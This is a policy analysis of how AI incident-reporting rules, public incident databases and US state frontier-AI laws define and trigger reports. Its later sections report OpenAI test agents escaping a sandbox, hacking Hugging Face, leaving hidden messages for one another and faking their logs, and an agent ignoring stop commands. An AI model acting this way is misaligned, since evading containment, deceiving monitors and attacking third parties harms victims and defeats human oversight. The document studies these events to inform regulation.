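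To test the framework, Gomez and colleagues worked through ten documented incidents by hand. They then varied details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the result would change. Five incidents led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no action. One of the five involved thousands of unconnected users who made sexualised images of real people with the chatbot Grok, at a peak of about 6,700 images an hour. A definition applied to each image separately could have missed the scale of the harm.

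One of the three discarded cases was an allegation that OpenAI failed to alert the authorities about a user's violent conversations before he carried out a school shooting. The framework excluded it because the AI could have helped detect the danger but did not cause it. A drafter who wants such failures reported needs to include a separate duty to report threats.

The exercise was a good way to find rules that people can't apply, but ten selected cases can't provide a miss rate or a false-trigger rate. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might have reached different results.

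They also found that no company can detect some patterns on its own. A Russian-funded influence campaign left no signal in any AI developer's systems, and intelligence agencies, journalists and media auditors had to uncover it. Grouping incidents by cause therefore requires developers to share data and sometimes requires information from outside the industry.

Some harms, such as the psychological harm some people suffer while using chatbots, have no separate events to group. For these, Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, propose setting an acceptable baseline and deciding how large or fast a change should trigger escalation. This would catch a sudden deterioration, but it could make existing harm look normal. If 2% were the baseline for wrongful rejections, the 1,000 applicants would never trigger a report. A regulator should therefore approve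 the baseline and also set an absolute limit, particularly since Gomez and colleagues warn that developers will otherwise set their own baselines.

### When the clock starts

Suppose the screening tool's fault began on 1 March, an employer complained on 10 April and an audit confirmed the fault on 1 June. With a 15-day deadline, the starting point changes the due date by three months:

| The clock starts at | Report due | What the company has a reason to do |
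|---|---|---|
| The event | 16 March | Detect faults quickly, but hide any that it finds after the deadline |
| First awareness | 25 April | Avoid looking for faults |
| Confirmation | 16 June | Investigate slowly |

Starting the clock when the company becomes aware of an incident is usually fairest, because a company can't report what it doesn't know. To discourage deliberate ignorance, the law can start the clock when the company knew or should have known about the incident, and can require basic monitoring so that "should have known" has a clear meaning.

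The rule must also specify what the company has to know before the clock starts. On 10 April, the company knew about one complaint but didn't know there were 500 victims. If the clock starts only when the company knows that the incident passed the threshold, the company can postpone its report by not counting the victims. A better rule would give it ten days after a credible complaint to estimate the number of people affected. The reporting clock would start when it finished the estimate or when the ten days ran out, whichever came first.

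The deadline can vary with the harm, as in the EU AI Act, which allows 2, 10 or 15 days. DORA sets much shorter limits that run from two starting points. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (2025), a firm has to send its first notice within four hours of classifying an incident as major and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. If the bank learned of its faulty fraud filter at 14:30 on Tuesday and classified the incident as major at 18:00, the notice would be due at 22:00 that day.

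Firms that take more than 24 hours to classify an incident get an exception. If the bank classified the incident at 10:00 on Friday, it would have until 14:00 that day to report it. This makes sense for an incident that grows, since the complaints that make it major may not arrive until Thursday. But it also gives a firm more time if it classifies slowly. An AI law could avoid that by starting the clock when the company first had facts that met the threshold, even if no one had classified the incident.

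### Early notice, update and final report

An early clock is practical only if the first report can be incomplete. DORA therefore divides reporting into three stages, which a drafter could adapt for the screening tool:

| Stage | DORA deadline | Main contents under DORA | Equivalent for the screening tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| First notice | 4 hours after classification, normally within 24 hours of awareness | What happened, how the firm discovered it, which criteria it met and which countries it affected | The tool's version, the complaint, and whether the tool is still running |
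| Update | 72 hours after the first notice, and again when normal service returns | When it began, which services it affected and any temporary fixes | An estimate of how many people it wrongly rejected, and any steps to stop further harm |
| Final report | One month after the latest update | Root cause, permanent fix and costs | The cause, the correction, and how many applicants received a new review |

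A firm can later reclassify an incident as non-major, so an early notice that turns out to be a false alarm has less serious consequences.

The thresholds should depend on facts that are available at the first stage. DORA doesn't require a full account of costs until the final report, but when a firm classifies an incident, it may have to judge whether they will exceed €100,000. AFME says this is difficult to do in real time, and its criticism is convincing on this point. The number of people affected and the length of an outage are usually better early indicators, even when estimated.

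AFME also complains that the 72-hour update often repeats the first notice when a weekend falls in between, and it wants three business days instead. For AI, the deadline could depend on whether the system is still running. A screening tool that keeps rejecting people over the weekend justifies an update on Sunday, but the update can wait until Tuesday if the company has switched the tool off.

Regulators also have to follow up on the last stage, the final report. By 5 February 2026, they had received no final report for about 15% of the major incidents firms notified in 2025, although some of those incidents may still have been open. A firm has to explain the root cause in the final report, so without it a regulator can't reliably tell whether two incidents came from the same fault.

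## Applying a definition in public incident databases

On 1 March 2026, a Waymo robotaxi reportedly obstructed an ambulance heading to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas. The story is now Incident 1543 in the AI Incident Database (AIID). *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists it among 148 new records between May and July. Public databases like this one have applied their definitions to thousands of stories, so they provide good evidence of how a definition works in practice.

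### One story in three databases

The AIID covers any "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is "implicated". Anyone can submit a story, and human editors decide whether it qualifies. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) lists five questions for editors. Was there a specific event? Does the source identify an AI system? Did that system help cause the harm? Was there harm, or a credible near harm? Does at least one source support the basic account?

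The third and most demanding question is whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. This is a stricter test than the word "implicated" suggests. Editors apply it to what the sources allege, so they don't have to wait for an investigator. The Austin story passes because the ambulance would presumably have got through sooner without the robotaxi. It also passes the fourth question, whether or not a patient suffered, because the guide normally treats interference with an emergency response as an incident.

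If a regulator opened an investigation six weeks later, the AIID's editors would add the notice to Incident 1543, because they treat investigations, lawsuits and recalls as later stages of the original event. If another Waymo car blocked another ambulance for similar reasons, the editors could list that event as a "variant" of Incident 1543 or give it a separate record.

The OECD's monitor uses language models to make these decisions. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news-tracking service called Event Registry groups articles about the same event, and the monitor examines about 1,000 AI-related groups a day. OpenAI models label each group an incident, a hazard or unrelated, first from a summary and then article by article. Each group gets the most common label among its articles. If two of three articles about the ambulance focused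 on what might have happened to a patient, the monitor could label the event a hazard.

The monitor adds articles to an event for four days. The OECD warns that later articles are likely to become separate events, even though a model compares each new event with the ten most similar existing ones. The regulator's notice could therefore lead the monitor to count the blocked ambulance as two events.

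The AIAAIC Repository, which collects AI, algorithmic and automation incidents and controversies, also accepts public submissions. Sidhu and colleagues quote its definition, which begins "a sudden known or unknown event that becomes public" and includes events that only potentially cause harm. The Austin story fits this definition, but a hiring tool that slowly disadvantages one group might not, because nothing sudden happens. The definition also requires the event to become public, whereas the other two databases depend on publicity without mentioning it in their definitions.

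In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) counted 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID) and 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the OECD's monitor. Both have grown since. The AIID's *Large language model developers* page includes an incident numbered 1783, and the OECD's listing showed about 17,048 incidents and hazards around September 2026.

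The OECD has six times as many incidents as the AIID, probably mostly because the two databases differ in how they find and merge stories. The definitions can't easily explain the gap. The AIID accepts allegations and near harm, while the OECD requires actual harm for an incident, so one might expect the AIID to have more.

### Where the AIID's editors drew the line

Two years after the AIID's public launch, its review queue held a backlog of submissions that described a risk but no event. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) explained that the definition of an incident was "eventy", so general concerns about AI didn't fit. The AIID now files such material as an "issue". *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviewed more than 750 incidents and described years of work on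 the editors' guidelines, prompted by changing technology, new kinds of harm and frequent discussion.

The current guide settles many of the ambiguous cases:

| Usually an incident | Usually not an incident |
|---|---|
| A lawyer files a brief citing a case that an AI made up | The lawyer catches the fake case in a private draft |
| A robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power | The robot detects the problem and shuts itself down |
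| A chatbot outage interrupts emergency care | Thousands of users can't reach a chatbot |
| A tool wrongly rejects an identifiable group of job applicants | A study finds a statistical disparity but no identifiable cases |

The robot example shows why a drafter shouldn't copy a database's rules into a reporting law. The AIID counts a near harm only if something independent of the system prevented the outcome, so it excludes a robot that stopped itself. That rule suits a public archive, whose editors would rarely learn of such a case. A regulator may well want to know about it, particularly if the shutdown was the last working safeguard.

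The guide also lets editors create several records from one story. If a propaganda campaign includes a fake video that did separate damage, editors can record both the campaign and the video, and link them. This makes each easier to find, but anyone who adds up the records counts some of the same harm twice.

### Labels and how far annotators agree

Coding schemes are used to classify stories that the AIID has already accepted, so they affect what a researcher counts but not what enters the database. For example, the harm framework from Georgetown's CSET separates tangible harm, which requires observable injury, loss or damage, from intangible harm. It also separates harm that has occurred from harm that may still occur.

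It can be hard to tell an incident that caused harm from a near miss. In an early round of coding, summarised by the AI Incident Database, annotators judged that 41 incidents had caused harm and 15 were near misses, but they couldn't tell for another 44. A database that only included incidents that caused harm would have had to guess about those 44 or leave them out.

The Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF) scheme describes what an AI system was for, which technology it used and how it failed. Annotators mark each label "known" or "potential". In the Austin case, the system's goal is known, but the technical failure would be labeled potential until Waymo or an investigator explained it. Researchers who count only known failures will miss cases that nobody investigated, but if they include potential failures they will count some guesses.

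MIT's schemes sort incidents by cause and by seven broad domains of risk, such as discrimination or malicious use. MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to apply these schemes to AIID reports and to rate severity and risk under the EU's AI Act. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compared eight models' answers on ten incidents with the answers two experts agreed on after classifying the incidents independently and discussing them.

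The experts often disagreed at first. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.31 for severity (100 ratings) and 0.56 for the EU risk level (ten ratings). Both experts had read the same reports and used the same instructions. Companies applying a legal threshold of "serious" harm could disagree in the same way, since they would have to make a similar judgement with less time.

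Four of the eight models initially did worse than chance on the EU risk level. After the researchers clarified the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 matched or beat the experts' level of agreement on all five schemes. But the researchers revised the instructions using the same ten incidents they tested the models on, and plan to test the instructions on new ones. They also compared the models with the experts' final consensus, but compared the experts with each other before any discussion. A consensus is easier to match because it removes some individual mistakes.

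Raters seem to agree more when the question is narrower. Mengesha and colleagues asked people and a model whether AIID records matched a precise description, such as an injury or property damage involving an autonomous vehicle. Three people rated the vehicle records, and four rated records about chatbots and self-harm.

| Average agreement on whether a record matched | Between people | Between the model and people |
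|---|---|---|
| Autonomous vehicles | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Chatbots and self-harm | 0.68 | 0.81 |

With so few raters, the model's lead may be due to chance. Both studies also started with records the AIID had already accepted, so neither measured whether two editors would accept the same stories.

### Press coverage as the hidden trigger

News articles are the main source for the AIID and the only regular source for the OECD's monitor. In parametric insurance terms, the target harm is harm from AI, the indicator is a published story, and the trigger is a story that fits the definition. A harm that no journalist reports will probably be a missed event, even if it fits the definition.

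Mengesha and colleagues list six steps between a harm and a database record. Someone has to notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved and keep a record of it. That record has to reach someone who reports it, the report has to reach the database, and the report has to fit the database's definition. Only the last step depends on the definition. If a type of harm had an 80% chance of passing each step, about 26% of cases would appear in the database. With a 50% chance at each step, fewer than 2% would.

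Some harms are much more likely than others to appear in public incident databases. A death caused by a robotaxi in the United States is very likely to appear. A credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English may never appear, because each victim loses a little and nobody sees the pattern.

Coverage also depends on who searches for incidents and submits them. Mengesha and colleagues found that 123 named contributors had made 4,932 of the AIID's 5,866 submissions, or 84%. Most submit articles they come across in their ordinary reading. In the batch that included the Austin story, at least 15 of the 148 new records concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton explains that reports of AI-generated videos around the country's election led him to search the local press and work backwards. His search preserved cases that the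 international press had largely ignored. But a chart of incidents by country would show a surge in Kosovo partly because one editor searched there.

Growing interest in AI can make incidents appear to surge when they haven't. The OECD notes that incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. Neither trend measures harm, because the number of incident stories can rise when more journalists cover AI, and their share can fall when those journalists write more about other topics, such as AI companies' stock prices.

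Incident databases can prompt news coverage that they later record. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* describes how an AIID blog post called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later, the Guardian reported that a "study" had found such fraud on an industrial scale. Software that searches the news for incidents could mistake an article like that for a report of new fraud.

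### SORT and the records that aren't events

Mengesha and colleagues propose that researchers fix a precise question before they count anything. Their SORT framework has four parts: the subject at risk, the opportunity for harm, the risk event and the timeframe. For the Austin case, researchers might ask how many of the ambulances on emergency calls (subject) that encounter a robotaxi (opportunity) are delayed by it (risk event) each year (timeframe). Writing out the question makes it clear that the databases lack the number of encounters that went smoothly.

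The main test covered conversations in which a chatbot encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm in US users who had sought support. It involved searching both databases for 2024 and 2025, then reading the matching records.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **OECD monitor:** matching records | 8 | 77 |
| **OECD monitor:** individual cases left after removing duplicates and general stories | 1 | 3 |
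| **AIID:** matching records | 2 | 12 |
| **AIID:** individual cases | 2 | 6 |

Most of the OECD's records, which suggest that harm rose almost tenfold, were duplicates or what Mengesha and colleagues call composite narratives, which describe a general pattern rather than a single event. The AIID had fewer such records, but they could distort a total even more. Its total rose from two instances of harm in 2024 to an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 in 2025. Two records accounted for nearly all of the 2025 total, and one of them covered OpenAI's own estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal thinking.

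Under the AIID's guide, aggregate claims without identifiable events should normally be classified as issues, and these records show how hard that rule is to apply. A story about thousands of people in distress seems too important to leave out, but if it is entered as one incident, it counts the same as a single death. If a researcher counts the people affected instead, that one record dominates the total.

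SORT's second step is to estimate harm and exposure separately, because harm can rise either when a technology becomes more dangerous or when more people use it. Mengesha and colleagues then classify the result as one of four trends. "Escalating" means harm per use is rising while use is stable or growing, and "mitigating" means harm per use is stable or falling while use is growing. "Concentrating" and "receding" cover falling use. They use a fifth label, "unclassifiable", when the evidence is too weak, and they applied it to deepfake scams and to AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms.

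For chatbots and self-harm, they estimated that relevant conversations rose from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, while those with a harmful response rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. The harmful share fell from 60% to about a third, and they classified the trend as mitigating. However, they calculated only a 58.6% probability that this label was correct.

Even that may be too confident, because Mengesha and colleagues calculated the number of harmful conversations by multiplying the number of relevant conversations by the share of undesired responses that OpenAI had published for its own models. The falling rate is therefore OpenAI's test result applied to other companies' chatbots too. If Character.AI's chatbots got worse over the same period, the estimate would not show it. Still, the method makes this assumption visible, which a chart of rising incident counts would not.

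### Can a model correct for press coverage?

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* takes a more statistical approach. It borrows from infectious disease monitoring, where officials also have to act on incomplete reports, and places each type of AI harm in one of six phases. The phases range from no known cases, through rapid expansion, to rare and under control.

The model starts with AIID counts. It can estimate how long reports take to appear and correct recent counts, which would otherwise be too low. It can also divide the counts by a measure of use, such as miles driven, and remove changes that track public attention, measured by Google searches. It then uses statistical methods to look for points where the adjusted series shifts to a new level.

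The AIID's autonomous-vehicle data can be checked against state records, because California requires companies that test these vehicles to report every collision. The researchers compared the two sources over the 85 months that both cover. The correlation between the monthly counts was 0.123, so one explains about 1.5% of the variation in the other. Shifting the series to allow for slow reporting raised the correlation only to 0.199. The researchers also assigned phases to each series separately, and the phases matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. The AIID had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, but no month was in the "no evidenced occurrence" phase based on the state's reports.

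The comparison is somewhat unfair to the AIID, because California's reports include minor bumps that no newspaper would cover, and the AIID's cases included Teslas under human supervision, which aren't autonomous. The AIID might track serious crashes much better than collisions in general. But someone with only the AIID's data could not have known how far its pattern differed from the official one.

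The second case study covers 296 deepfake incidents, for which no official count exists. After adjusting for attention and for the popularity of deepfake software on the code-sharing site GitHub, the researchers found a lasting rise from March 2022, about a year before the raw count surged. The result held when they varied their model's settings, so it doesn't depend on one arbitrary choice, but the adjustments may not have removed the bias.

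The correction for media attention remains untested. The researchers used it for deepfakes, where they had nothing to check it against, and left it out for autonomous vehicles, where they could have checked it. Google searches are also an imperfect measure of press bias. They wouldn't show that an editor had spent a month on one country. If a real wave of deepfake fraud makes people search for the term, the model also subtracts some of the harm it is meant to measure.

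The researchers agree that a model alone can't determine the phase, and they recommend panels of experts who combine its output with knowledge of the industry. As an example, they used AIID records to identify turning points in California, including Cruise's arrival in 2022 and its withdrawal after the October 2023 crash. But they assumed that companies rarely make their cars less safe, and that the number of miles driven therefore determines the risk. A regulator may be monitoring because it doubts that assumption. The researchers had also already seen the official data, so a panel that hadn't seen it would provide a fairer test.

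### What the databases can and can't support

One well-documented record is enough to prove that something can happen. The AIID's additions in mid-2026 include a Meta support bot that reportedly helped people take over Instagram accounts, hidden instructions to an AI in a Brazilian court petition, and an agent that reportedly tried to delete a researcher's emails despite commands to stop. A drafter can check whether a proposed definition would cover cases like these. The databases can also provide a minimum number of cases if someone first removes duplicates and general stories.

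Like NHTSA's raw crash counts, the databases can't be used to rank companies by safety, and an absence of records isn't evidence of safety. The same batch contains at least six records about Waymo, whose cars had driven more than 200 million autonomous miles by February 2026, and two about Zoox, a robotaxi company whose mileage the records don't give. Atherton and McGregor add that a company's count can change when editors merge duplicate entries or add missing labels, even if nothing new has happened.

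Calculating an incident rate requires a fuller count of harm and a measure of use. Mengesha and colleagues could estimate a rate for automated vehicles because NHTSA requires crash reports. They found 537 crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, but the estimated distance driven more than tripled, so the rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 crashes per million miles. Some of that fall may come from a change in the definition, since NHTSA added its $1,000 damage threshold in June 2025.

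## Reporting laws in US states and the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. California had required AI developers to report "critical safety incidents" since January, but state officials concluded that the break-in did not qualify as one. New York and Illinois have passed laws with nearly the same definition, so from 2027 a similar break-in might not qualify there either.

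### California's four limbs

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose AI model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its definition of a critical safety incident has four limbs, and an event qualifies if it meets any one of them:

1. **Weights.** Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
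2. **Catastrophe.** Harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
3. **Loss of control.** Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
4. **Deception.** A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

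The catastrophe and deception limbs both rely on the term "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must do one of three things:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
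- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The law excludes risks from information that is already public, risks from lawful federal activity, and harm involving other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage.

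A developer has 15 days from "discovering" an incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). If the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The reporting form covers the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model.

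Every frontier developer must report, but only large ones, with more than $500 million in annual revenue, face a civil penalty of up to $1 million for failing to do so.

### New York and Illinois

The three laws differ more in their deadlines than in their definitions:

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Takes effect** | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
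| **Normal deadline** | 15 days from discovering the incident | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred, or from learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it did | 72 hours from learning facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred |
| **Imminent danger to life** | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| **Report goes to** | Cal OES | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general |
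| **Maximum penalty for large developers** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The "reasonable belief" wording can matter more than the number of days. Suppose a developer finds signs on 1 August that its agents faked their activity logs, and an investigation confirms this on 1 September. In New York or Illinois, the signs could start the reporting period, making the report due on 4 August. In California, the developer could argue that it only "discovered" the incident on 1 September and had until 16 September to report it. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) describes the difference as a win for New York's legislators, since Governor Kathy Hochul had proposed California's 15 days.

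New York's legislators had to concede more on the definition. According to Sidhu and colleagues, an earlier version of the RAISE Act tied safety incidents to "critical harm", which meant the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or $1 billion in damage. Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The final text, in *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), copies California's four limbs and its threshold of more than 50 people. Some summaries still give the old threshold for New York. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), for example, lists it as 100 people, though it correctly gives 50 for California and Illinois.

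New York's definition became narrower overall, even though its casualty threshold fell from 100 to 50. The earlier bill didn't require anyone to be hurt. The San Francisco Public Press reported in 2025 that an event would have been reportable if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The bill's examples included a model acting without a user's request, a model escaping and humans losing control of a model. Agents that escape from a test and attack another company would have had a good chance of qualifying. In the final text, three of the four parts of the definition require actual harm.

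Illinois also uses the 50-person threshold and, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), excludes the same things from catastrophic risk as the other two states. The main difference is that Illinois requires an annual independent audit of large developers, starting in 2028. An auditor could check whether a developer had failed to report an incident, a check that neither of the other laws provides for. But the audit tests compliance with the law, so it might not reveal dangerous events outside the definition.

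### What happened in July

OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability internally. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks, and had confined the agents to an isolated environment. The agents got out, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently looking for information that would help them with the test. Their task was to hack within the test, and nobody had told them to attack a real company.

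Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and disclosed it on 16 July, before OpenAI had connected the attack to its own test. The Office of Rep. Casar's *Oversight Letter to OpenAI* notes that the intrusion appears to have happened several days before OpenAI became aware of it. A reporting clock that starts when the developer discovers an incident would not have been running during those days, even though Hugging Face already knew about the attack.

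OpenAI called the event "an unprecedented incident" in a statement quoted in Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026), and promised a technical report. It published the 38-page report on 26 August, according to MLex's *OpenAI issues technical report on Hugging Face hack* (2026).

Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, also investigated. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, they found that agents had left hidden messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack. The investigation covered only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded.

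### Applying the definition

The part of the definition that covers model weights does not apply because nobody died or suffered a bodily injury. Without such harm, it would not apply even if the agents had copied OpenAI's most advanced model to a server abroad.

The catastrophe limb fails because the harm was nowhere near 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

The loss-of-control clause comes closest to describing the event, because OpenAI lost control of its agents and they harmed another company. But the clause also requires death or bodily injury, so damage to a company's systems doesn't qualify.

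That leaves deception, the only limb that can apply before anyone is hurt. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, considers it possible that the break-in met some of this limb's elements but "far less clear" that it met them all. The evidence on each is mixed:

| Element | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|
| The model used deceptive techniques against its developer | Agents hid messages and faked logs | Some of this may have been aimed at the test's scoring, not at OpenAI's staff |
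| It did so to subvert controls or monitoring | False logs make monitoring less reliable | An agent's purpose is hard to prove |
| This happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour | The test measured hacking, not deception of OpenAI | A hacking test encourages agents to get around controls |
| It demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk | The agents carried out an unsupervised cyberattack and evaded control, both of which are in the law's list | The law sets no baseline for "increased" |

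The last element, an increase in risk, is the hardest to establish. A developer could say that it already knew its model was good at hacking, so the break-in didn't show any increase. On that reading, the more dangerous a developer believes its model to be, the less it has to report. OpenAI could also argue that the behavior of a model without its usual filters is weak evidence about the released product. That argument is weaker, because the definition of catastrophic risk covers the development and storage of a model as well as its use and deployment.

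On the published evidence, the first three elements were probably met, but it is unclear whether the fourth was. SB 53 calls for a liberal interpretation that serves its purposes, which favours reporting in doubtful cases. A company's lawyers may still prefer the narrower reading, since no court has ruled on the question.

### Does the law exclude evaluations?

KQED's and Mission Local's descriptions of SB 53 are too broad. KQED reported that the law "expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running", and Mission Local likewise described it as covering incidents that happen outside an evaluation.

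The exclusion appears only in the deception limb. If an agent in the same hacking test had disabled a hospital's computers and a patient had died as a result, OpenAI would have had to report the death under the loss-of-control limb, even though it happened during an evaluation.

Even within the deception limb, the exclusion covers only evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior". That makes sense when researchers deliberately tempt a model to deceive them, because the state would learn little from a report each time the model did so. A test of hacking ability has a different purpose. OpenAI could argue that the two kinds of test overlap, but the law doesn't exempt testing in general, and a developer that thought it did could wrongly withhold reports of serious accidents.

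### The state's view

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told two California Assembly committees at a hearing on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report. A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that the law was not meant to require a report each time an AI company is involved in a cybersecurity incident.

That is a fair description of the law, but it doesn't settle this case. In most cybersecurity incidents involving an AI company, the company is the victim, whereas here its own agents were the attackers. Neither statement, as Mission Local reports it, explains which element of the deception limb was missing.

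Snow gave his view 16 days before OpenAI published its technical report, and METR's findings about faked logs also came out in late August, so there was much less public evidence of deception when he spoke. Evidence will often arrive late under a law that depends on whether a model deceived its developer, because the developer holds the logs and may need weeks to understand them. New York's "reasonable belief" standard would help with the delay, but not with the uncertainty about what counts as increased risk.

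### A failure or a narrow law working as intended?

Whether the break-in was a missed event depends on whether the law was meant to catch only serious harm or also to give early warning.

The law's history supports the narrow reading. The San Francisco Public Press found that the July 2025 draft would have required developers to report the theft or unauthorised modification of model weights if it could lead to safety risks. An amendment on 5 September limited the requirement to cases that result in death or injury. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists this among several changes made to address opponents' concerns, and describes it as reducing some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". Legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits.

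The change drew criticism well before the break-in. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, told the Public Press that someone with full control of a stolen model could train away its safeguards. If the theft were reported only after someone was injured as a result, the report would come too late to prevent the injury.

But the law's findings support a broader purpose. In them, the legislature lists AI-enabled hacking and loss of control as possible sources of catastrophic risk, and says that timely reports help the government respond if "advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public. The ability of hundreds of agents to coordinate an attack on a real company is such a capability.

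Judged by those findings, the break-in was a missed event. Cal OES may have applied the law's text correctly, but legislators had kept early warning as an aim while removing most of the reporting triggers that could have provided it.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, has become more critical of the outcome. In July he told KQED that he still thought the law was strong, but that the work wasn't finished. He later told Mission Local that SB 1047, his more demanding bill from 2024, would have covered the break-in because it gave the state several ways to act. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill, which would also have required annual outside audits. Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman behind the RAISE Act, called the veto a mistake. In September Wiener and Bores joined an Illinois legislator in asking AI companies to agree on a safety pact (KTVU, *Lawmakers call on AI companies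 to establish safety pact*, 2026).

Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". That is only partly true. The law requires an annual review of the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", so the review covers who has to report but not what they have to report. New York's law is more flexible here because its new office can consider additional reporting requirements, and from 2028 the office's annual report must include any updates to the law that it recommends.

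Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. If developers report nothing, the state can't easily tell whether nothing happened, whether the events fell below the reporting threshold, or whether companies ignored the law.

Congressman Ro Khanna, who had opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local that the federal government was better placed to regulate. On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a rule requiring AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents.

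The missing report did little damage in this case, because Hugging Face and OpenAI both disclosed the break-in. The risk is greater when nobody does. Mission Local cites a Reuters report that OpenAI agents had hijacked a German website in May, which wasn't disclosed until September. SB 53 didn't cover that event either, nor the intrusions that Anthropic and Meta disclosed after OpenAI's. When the law doesn't require a report, the state learns about such events only if a company, a victim or a journalist reveals them.

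### OpenAI's proposed trigger

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring monitoring of models in training or evaluation for "potential serious incidents". Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company's definition of these incidents as "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and also "compromise the third party's confidential information".

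The request was a change of position for OpenAI. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* notes that the company had opposed SB 1047 and did not back SB 53 until after Newsom signed it. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, which supported both bills, welcomed the proposal. He wrote that the idea that a model can be dangerous before its release is still new to policymakers, and that hearing it from OpenAI helps.

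The quoted wording calls for monitoring but doesn't require a developer to report what it finds, and it sets no recipient or deadline for reports. If legislators added this wording to SB 53 without changing the definition of a critical safety incident, a developer could detect another break-in and still have no clear duty to tell the state.

Suppose they did attach a reporting duty to OpenAI's wording. It would work well for the Hugging Face case but less well for others:

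| Event | Reportable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agents in a test break into Hugging Face | Yes | They bypassed its security and reached confidential data |
| A model in a test escapes its isolated environment and posts on a public website | Probably not | It didn't compromise anyone's confidential information |
| An agent in a test shuts down a hospital's computers without reading any files | Probably not | The information stayed confidential |
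| A customer's agent breaks into another company | No | The model was no longer in training or evaluation |
| A thief copies a developer's model weights | No | The thief's conduct was the problem, not the model's |
| A model in a test hacks an invented company on an isolated network | Possibly | The same conduct "could" work against a real company |

The escaped model in the second row is a real case. KQED reports that OpenAI paused a pre-release model after it left its isolated environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub.

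Two choices in the wording explain most of the events it misses. The wording covers only training and evaluation, although an agent can do the same damage after release or while a developer uses it internally. It also joins its two conditions with "and", so an agent that destroys data or disrupts a service may not qualify unless it also compromises confidential information.

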